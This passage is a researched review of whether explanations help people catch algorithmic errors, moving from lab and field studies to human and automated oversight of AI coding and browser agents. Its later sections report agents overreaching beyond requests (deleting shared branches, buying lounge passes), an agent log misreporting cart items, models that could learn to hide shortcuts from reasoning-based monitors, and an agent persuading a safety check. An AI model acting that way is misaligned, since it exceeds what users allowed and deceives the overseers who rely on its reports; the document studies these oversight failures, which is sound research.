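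*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg that varied access to the prediction itself. It covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers from 2013 and 2014. For a random half of the job seekers, the caseworker saw an algorithm's forecast of how long the person would be unemployed. The canton wanted caseworkers to help those at risk of long unemployment, but the caseworkers put more effort into people with short forecasts, who then found work even sooner.

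Arni and Körtner attribute their result to blame, since a supervisor is more likely to suspect the caseworker if someone with a good forecast stays unemployed. The experiment included no recommended action to override and no explanations to compare, so it provides no direct evidence about overrides or explanations. But a written reason could have a similar effect, because an employee who wrongly overrides a well-argued recommendation may be blamed more.

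### Control and track records

Employers can also change how people use an algorithm without explaining individual recommendations. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* cites Kohei Kawaguchi's field experiment with a retail business, *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, as evidence that people are less averse to an algorithm when they have more control over it. Greater willingness to use an algorithm doesn't establish that workers reject the recommendations they should.

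More control can improve results, however. The same survey describes an experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US car parts chain. Letting staff adjust the forecasts that fed the inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, although some adjustments were surely mistakes. Products with high margins and little sales history were among those with the largest gains. Unlike the Tapestry allocators, these employees adjusted an input before the algorithm made its recommendation.

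Another option is to show people how well the algorithm has done in the past. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports that this helped inventory managers most with products that had low sales and uncertain demand, and that weaker managers benefited more. At Tapestry, an understandable model did badly under uncertainty. A track record gives managers a reason to trust the algorithm without inviting arguments about specific events such as last week's tour group, but it doesn't show which of today's recommendations is wrong.

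## Why do explanations often fail, and when do they work?

A heatmap helped factory workers catch an AI's mistakes, but few other explanations used in real workplaces clearly improved people's hit rates. Laboratory experiments can help show why, because the experimenter decides which advice is wrong and can change one feature of the explanation at a time.

Many of the best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used simulated AIs or simple statistical models, so they don't reflect what AI can do now. The results are still informative because people's habits change more slowly than AI does, though newer studies have qualified several of them.

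### How large is the average effect?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose among fixed answers. People who saw AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people working alone. But they scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who saw AI advice without explanations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

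Haag also graded the studies by their risk of bias, and the more rigorous ones found smaller benefits.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The true average gain in accuracy may therefore be close to zero. The gain didn't differ significantly between feature importance (0.11), similar examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02). Results varied considerably between studies, so the small average probably combines some explanations that help with others that do harm. Haag pooled only accuracy, which doesn't show whether people rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice.

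The results of a second meta-analysis look more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found no significant effect of explanations.

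This doesn't show that explanations have started to work, because the 2026 analysis compares people who had AI help with people who had none, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) shows how misleading that comparison can be. AI predictions made people in its experiment more accurate, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy further. Without a group that saw only the predictions, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with the whole gain. Haag's comparison is therefore the better guide to whether explanations help.

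### Is checking worth the effort?

One possible cause of failure is that checking an explanation costs the operator more than it seems worth. Reading pays only if

p × ΔH × C > r

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, ΔH is how much reading raises the chance of catching a wrong action, C is the cost of a miss, and r is the cost of reading. The formula leaves out any false overrides that reading prevents or causes.

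Suppose an operator who misses a wrong action has to spend an hour on repairs, and reading the explanation raises the chance of catching a wrong action from 60% to 80%.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Longest explanation worth reading |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72 seconds |
| 1% | 7.2 seconds |
| 0.1% | 0.72 seconds |

An operator can sensibly skip a 30-second explanation from a controller that errs 1% of the time. The designer can shorten the explanation or make it reveal more of the controller's errors. Even an explanation that exposed every error would be worth about 14 seconds of the operator's time.

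In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

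The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 squares on each side), people with the path accepted fewer wrong exits. If the reported estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about six, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 16. Accuracy also rose, so people weren't simply rejecting more exits, both right and wrong.

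This fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking an answer less work than solving the problem. In a small maze, solving the puzzle is about as quick as checking the path, but in a large one, following a coloured line takes much less work than solving it.

The researchers then directly varied how much effort checking took. Some participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. These directions worked no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about 2.5.

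*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzed older experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation tested helped people spot deceptive text, a task they did poorly without help. The value of explanations differed greatly between this task and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

Effort can't be the only obstacle, though. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't. They also expected its effect in the largest mazes to depend on people's "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking, and found no support for this. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high one. If effort were the only obstacle, explanations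 shouldn't have increased over-reliance among people who enjoy hard thinking.

Explanations may also distract people who have to act at the same time. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked alongside a software agent that took its own actions. The 24 people who received explanations scored 114 on average, compared with 125 for the 14 who didn't. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, but this task is more like supervising a controller than a maze task is.

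### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

A second possible cause is that a plausible reason makes people more confident in an action, whether or not it is right. An operator may read the whole explanation and still accept a wrong action.

The cleanest test is in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI. The AI combined an assessment of each car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so participants could not use agreement to tell whether the advice was correct.

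People who could see that the two assessments agreed followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions, even though disagreement is usually considered a reason to be suspicious of advice.

The participants' response was understandable, because two sources that agree are usually better evidence than one, and nobody had told them that this AI was an exception. The experiment shows that people respond to signs of reliability they can't test. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for reliability. This seems sensible, but they haven't shown that it works, and showing a conflict without saying what it meant had no effect.

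*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants' confidence rose over the course of the experiment, but explanations did not improve their accuracy. Participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

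According to the used-car paper's summary, an earlier paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. Later work suggests this doesn't always happen. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding a language model's analyses to the AI's advice didn't significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the advice.

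In the maze tasks, tedious written directions did not increase over-reliance, which is further evidence against the idea that the mere presence of a reason makes people trust the AI. Perhaps a reason has to be easy to read before it can persuade anyone. Lay people judging skin marks, for example, followed wrong advice most often when it came with a fluent written explanation.

### Detail that hides an error

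An explanation can also do harm by distracting people from the case itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model.

The model predicted a price by adding up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

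This kind of model predictably overvalues extra bathrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it counts $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, which few buyers would pay. A person who can see the formula has enough information to spot the mistake.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's simple formula corrected its mistaken prediction for an unusual apartment less than people who didn't. Seeing the formula also didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, so they got no benefit there to offset the harm. They did become better at guessing what the model would predict, so understanding a model evidently doesn't ensure that people notice its mistakes.

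The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved everyone's estimates, and people who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't. This is fairly good evidence for distraction, although the experiment used two invented apartments and lay participants.

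In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula afterward did no measurable harm. Estimating first may therefore be another remedy, but this experiment also differed from the first two in other ways, which may partly explain the result.

Allocators at Tapestry made the opposite mistake of troubleshooting overconfidently, perhaps because they had stories about the data. The apartment participants probably had few such stories and mostly saw numbers.

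Later studies have qualified the 2018 finding. Haag's pooled estimate for feature importance is slightly positive, so showing people what drives a prediction doesn't usually make them perform worse. Telling people in advance which kinds of case an AI gets wrong can help, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found. In its bird classification task, people who got these warnings fixed errors that most people with the AI alone didn't notice. In a task with reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the cases they described. People also relied on the AI more for cases the warnings didn't cover, which helps only if the warnings are fairly complete.

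### What happens when errors are rare?

People may stop watching a controller that hardly ever fails, and then they won't read even an excellent explanation. Some operators may reasonably decide that looking isn't worth the time, as in the case above where only 0.72 seconds of reading would be worthwhile. Others may try to keep watching but be unable to, as Bainbridge argued from experiments on vigilance. Higher stakes should bring back the attention of operators who chose to stop looking, but may do little for those who can't keep watching.

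The experiments with mazes and used cars can't test this, because the AI was wrong in 20% to 25% of cases. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same explanations, make the controller err often for one group and rarely for the other, and then introduce the same faults for both after several weeks. The month-long study of drivers, who became less attentive with experience, comes closer to real conditions, but the researchers didn't vary how often the car made mistakes.

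Attention may not always fade, since primary care clinicians showed little sign of getting used to new reminders. But a reminder appears on the screen and prompts the clinician to respond, whereas a controller can do the wrong thing without alerting the operator.

Operators also have little chance to learn what a bad explanation looks like when errors are rare. A controller that is right 99% of the time makes ten mistakes in 1,000 actions, and an operator who notices 60% of mistakes sees six of them.

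Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found signs that learning the right answers matters. They re-analysed the experiments from the 2024 review and compared each human–AI team with whichever of the two did better alone. Teams did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when participants got explanations but never learned the right answers. When participants also learned the right answer after each case, teams did better by 0.30, though the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

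This result is promising but tentative. Only 24 of the measurements combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment varied the feedback. The studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks or better explanations.

### Who gets the blame?

An operator may see that an action is probably wrong and still approve it, because a bad override would get them into more trouble than a bad approval. In the hypothetical plant at the start of this reference, the company wants the operator to step in whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 2%. But suppose managers question an operator who stops production for nothing and blame the software when a wrong action goes through. If a needless override is twice as bad for the operator as approving a wrong action, a self-interested operator would override only actions that are more than 67% likely to be wrong.

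An explanation that raised the operator's suspicion from 10% to 50% would then change nothing. It might help if it gave the operator evidence to show the manager afterwards.

The maze experiment confirms that people respond to incentives, but its bonus rewarded correct acceptances and correct overrides equally. A proper test would keep the explanation the same and vary only the penalties for wrong acceptances and wrong overrides. The study of Swiss caseworkers can't show how such penalties affect overrides, because it included none.

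Blame can also make people too quick to override, as when building operators override a working controller to head off complaints. Managers need to find out whether operators get into trouble for overriding unnecessarily or for failing to override, rather than assume that they will be too timid.

### Making people decide first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. People had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

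The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that each meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. All the AI designs included explanations, so the experiment measured the effect of the forcing, not of the explanations.

| | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
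| AI wrong: followed its advice | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced the influence of bad advice, raising the hit rate from 36% to 52%. But about half of those overrides led to another wrong answer, and people with no AI still did much better on these meals.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have become less accurate when the AI was right. A rough estimate from the averages is that their accuracy on those meals fell from 72% to 67%, which suggests that forcing raised false overrides by about five percentage points. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice.

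Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a controller errs 1% of the time, having operators override 19 percentage points more of its wrong actions and five points more of its right ones is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 26 times as much harm as a false override. That could easily be true in a refinery, but it seems unlikely for most heating decisions.

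Forcing has other drawbacks. The waiting design added 30 seconds to every decision, which would be too slow for a pilot and would annoy almost anyone else. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale versus 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences weren't significant. On the strictest measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, only people with a high need for cognition improved significantly.

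The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. The later skin-diagnosis experiments give some support to deciding first. But an operator watching a controller that acts every minute can't decide first on every action, and might have to do so for only a small sample.

### Sending people back to the evidence

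Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tried to make checking easier without forcing anyone to do it. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person judged 24 images with AI advice, which was wrong on six.

Half of the participants could open a card describing where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card contained no heatmap, confidence score or further diagnosis, so it was useful only to someone who went back to the X-ray.

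| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

As its designers intended, the card led people to look at the evidence more, especially when the advice was wrong. Judging from the reported switching rates, decisions on these images took only about a second longer.

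The effect on decisions is much less certain. With 28 people in each group and six wrong recommendations per person, the five-point difference in rejections could easily be chance, and Han and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. The task had only two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would have rejected half of the wrong advice, and even with the card, participants did only slightly better.

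Pointing people to the evidence therefore helps more with the effort of checking than with the skill it requires. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but a medical student told to inspect the lower corner of the lung still has to know what a blunted angle looks like.

### When should hits rise without more false overrides?

An explanation can help operators tell right actions from wrong ones only if it looks different for the two. Suppose the operator in the hypothetical plant reads half of the explanations and overrides whenever the action already looked wrong or the explanation seems to contain a flaw. In this example, 80% of wrong actions have explanations with visible flaws. The table assumes that reading takes no time or effort.

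| Right actions whose explanation also seems flawed | H | F | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation given | 0.60 | 0.050 | 2,495 |
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.055 | 1,742 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.145 | 2,636 |

The explanation helps operators catch equally many errors in the last two rows, but in the last row it does more harm than good. Right actions outnumber wrong ones there by 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false suspicion affects many right actions.

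Under this rule, false overrides can only increase. To prevent that, the operator must also use explanations to drop mistaken suspicions, for instance by seeing that a strange valve movement is keeping a column from flooding. The factory heatmap seems to have helped people both form justified suspicions and drop mistaken ones.

To check the controller's decision, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the controller's own account, such as the walls of a maze or a picture of a faultless product. The operator must also know enough to judge that evidence, which even radiologists found hard with faint lung lesions.

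Checking must also take less effort than redoing the task, and be quick enough to be worthwhile at the controller's real error rate. If 1% of actions are wrong, the operator who would lose an hour by missing an error should spend at most about seven seconds checking each action. In a laboratory test where a quarter of the actions are wrong, an explanation that takes three minutes to read would seem worthwhile.

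Finally, the operator has to be watching, and must be able to act on a well-founded doubt without being punished. A better explanation can't ensure either condition. If managers punish every unnecessary shutdown, operators are likely to approve actions that the explanation has shown to be doubtful.

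## Do people supervising AI agents catch wrong actions?

Many people who supervise AI agents have stopped reading explanations, so the explanations can't help them. They approve nearly every action an agent asks to take. In the largest test so far, most supervisors approved a clearly dangerous action.

Most of the figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The company published them in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would by default stop asking users to approve each action.

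### How a coding agent asks for permission

A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The agent reads files and chooses a command. Unless its settings already allow that command, it stops and shows a permission prompt with the text of the command and sometimes a short description or reason. The developer can allow the command once, allow commands of that kind without further prompts, or refuse.

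Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on a real incident. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine. To catch this, someone reading the approval prompt would have to notice that the command refers to the server and realise that the deletion is hard to undo. A reason such as "removing old branches, as requested" would sound fine but mention neither of these facts.

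An agent can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. The user can compare the plan with what they wanted without interpreting any commands.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

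A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 1% of the commands were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate may have risen from 93% because users paid less attention or because the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

The 39% is evidence that users will refuse an agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably true. But a developer may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design, and doing so wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a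 wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

We know how often users rejected plans, but Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans they accepted, so we don't know what share of bad plans they caught. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by He and colleagues in which taking part in planning didn't help people trust an agent appropriately.

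### A dangerous command among harmless ones

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands in approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of an automatic check, a separate language model that blocks actions if they look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown.

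| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If the tester and the check could each have stopped commands, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the alert fatigue that is a concern in hospitals, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

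Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its product, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain. I worry more about whether the results apply to developers at work, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete the company's database has more reason to stop. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

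The false override rate is missing too, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, d' would be about 0.8, poor but better than guessing. If they refused 13.6%, they couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all. For the same reason, we can't tell why refusals fell during the session. If false refusals also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, the testers could still tell the two kinds of command apart as well as before, and had just become more willing to approve everything.

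Anthropic also did not vary the explanation by giving some testers a better reason for the command or a clearer description of what it would do. The experiment therefore shows how badly people review ordinary prompts, but not whether a better explanation would have helped.

### Prompts in plain language

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

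People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. That gives a d' of about 1.8, so they could tell the two apart fairly well.

Several differences could explain why the participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions they saw were wrong, while Anthropic's testers saw only one wrong action in a whole session. Each prompt also described the action in plain words, including the recipient or the amount of money, so participants didn't have to work out what a command would do. The study took about 11 minutes, too little time for anyone to get very tired of prompts.

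The definition of a wrong action also differed. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even a harmless one. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have given more weight to the possible harm than to whether they had asked for the action. This is a sensible way to supervise an assistant, but it lowers the measured hit rate.

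Asking people to review fewer actions didn't help them catch more overreaches. For another group, a language model approved eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven overreaches. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaches, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts could still help a developer who sees hundreds.

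A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. The rate was 40% for people who had to approve every action and 46% for those who saw only the ten that the language model sent them. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it.

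### Users who switch the prompts off

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have almost the same effect. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

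A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

People who disengage from the prompts may still be supervising the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, while 40% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring. One interviewee described letting it run this way as "just hope it does the right thing".

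Switching off prompts can be reasonable if the agent can't reach anything valuable. In the same survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the sessions that bypassed prompts ran in such an environment.

Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans have used "auto mode", in which the automatic check decides whether to allow an action instead of prompting the user. By 12 November, this was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code asks the user again only in some cases, such as after the check has blocked three actions in a row. Many users therefore no longer see a command before it runs.

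Some users go back to approving actions by hand when more is at stake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer who verifies each action himself when the agent works on live infrastructure. Another reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. They may well catch more wrong actions than the testers did, since they read only a few prompts and choose which ones, but nobody has measured how often they do.

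This habit also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. If users choose manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people and auto mode's check were equally good at preventing it.

### What critics say about the automatic check

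In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour and that the check is better. But he points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

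The true miss rate may also be higher than 11%, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, that rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change and doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

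Independent researchers reported more misses in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested the check on deliberately ambiguous requests. One reason was that the check doesn't examine file edits inside the project folder, and the agent could do damage through them. Anthropic allows these edits because the user can review them afterwards.

A person answering prompts would face the same ambiguities, so none of this is a reason to go back to them. That person would have to judge each command in a few seconds, perhaps after dozens of others that day.

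### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers review agents' work but tend to focus on the code. Of the 105 people in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Reading the finished code won't show everything the agent did. A command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code.

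Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review for six of the seven types of action.

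People who inspected "diffs", which show exactly what a change adds and removes, less often approved four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely to both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, which allowed more than one answer, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. These self-reports may be flattering. Testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and although they were different people, that result makes it hard to believe that half of all users read carefully.

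Live monitoring is probably rarer than the surveys suggest. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on 2025 accounts from 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, of how they worked. They focused on instructions and plans beforehand and review afterwards, and rarely watched the agent work. Most had split their tasks into small pieces, so there was little to watch. Agents now run for hours, which makes watching even less practical.

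### Checking finished work

People who don't watch an agent work have to catch its mistakes at the end. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 people, using an agent that does tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

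The second study compared three summaries of the agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a checklist showing whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed, and a short text with links to the evidence. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist, although the tasks differed between formats. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that he could follow a similar process himself.

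A mostly sensible series of steps can still contain a bad one. For example, an agent can visit the right website and look for the right price but then guess it, and a flowchart of these steps looks much like one of a successful run.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display, with links to the evidence, and compared it with the ordinary record of steps. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which could easily be chance. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from people rejecting two correct answers with the old display but none with the new one.

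The new display did make people more confident. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the ordinary record. The researchers suggest that a column of green ticks may have contributed, since the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as complete, even if it wasn't.

### Are an agent's stated reasons good grounds for an override?

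An agent's account of its work can be wrong. In the first of those Microsoft studies, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the browser showed only two, and the user believed the log. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents said they sometimes doubt that agents do what they claim.

The account can also leave things out, and training could make this worse. Suppose a company wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts, but penalises it only when its written reasoning mentions one. The model could learn to take the same shortcuts without mentioning them, and someone who read only the reasoning would think its behaviour had improved.

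Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of a model's reasoning, not the full reasoning, and that even the full reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. They tested how several kinds of explanation affect people's judgement. High-school graduates, in groups of 25, judged whether a language model's answers to hard science and maths questions were correct. Half the answers were wrong. The d' values below are calculated from the acceptance rates.

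| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, the full reasoning improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the arguments for and against did. This doesn't support their conclusion that only the arguments improved it. With the full reasoning, people accepted more right answers and as many wrong ones as before. The arguments for and against were the most promising for catching errors, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could be chance.

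People also found the least informative accounts helpful. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 57%, even though a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 42% sometimes skip the reasoning or stop reading it early because they are short of time, tired or given too much information.

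Anthropic gives its automatic check the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds what the agent wrote about those commands so that the agent can't persuade the check to approve an action. When the company included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the check did worse on the test of overreaching actions. A person may respond differently to the agent's explanations, but the risk of being persuaded is similar.

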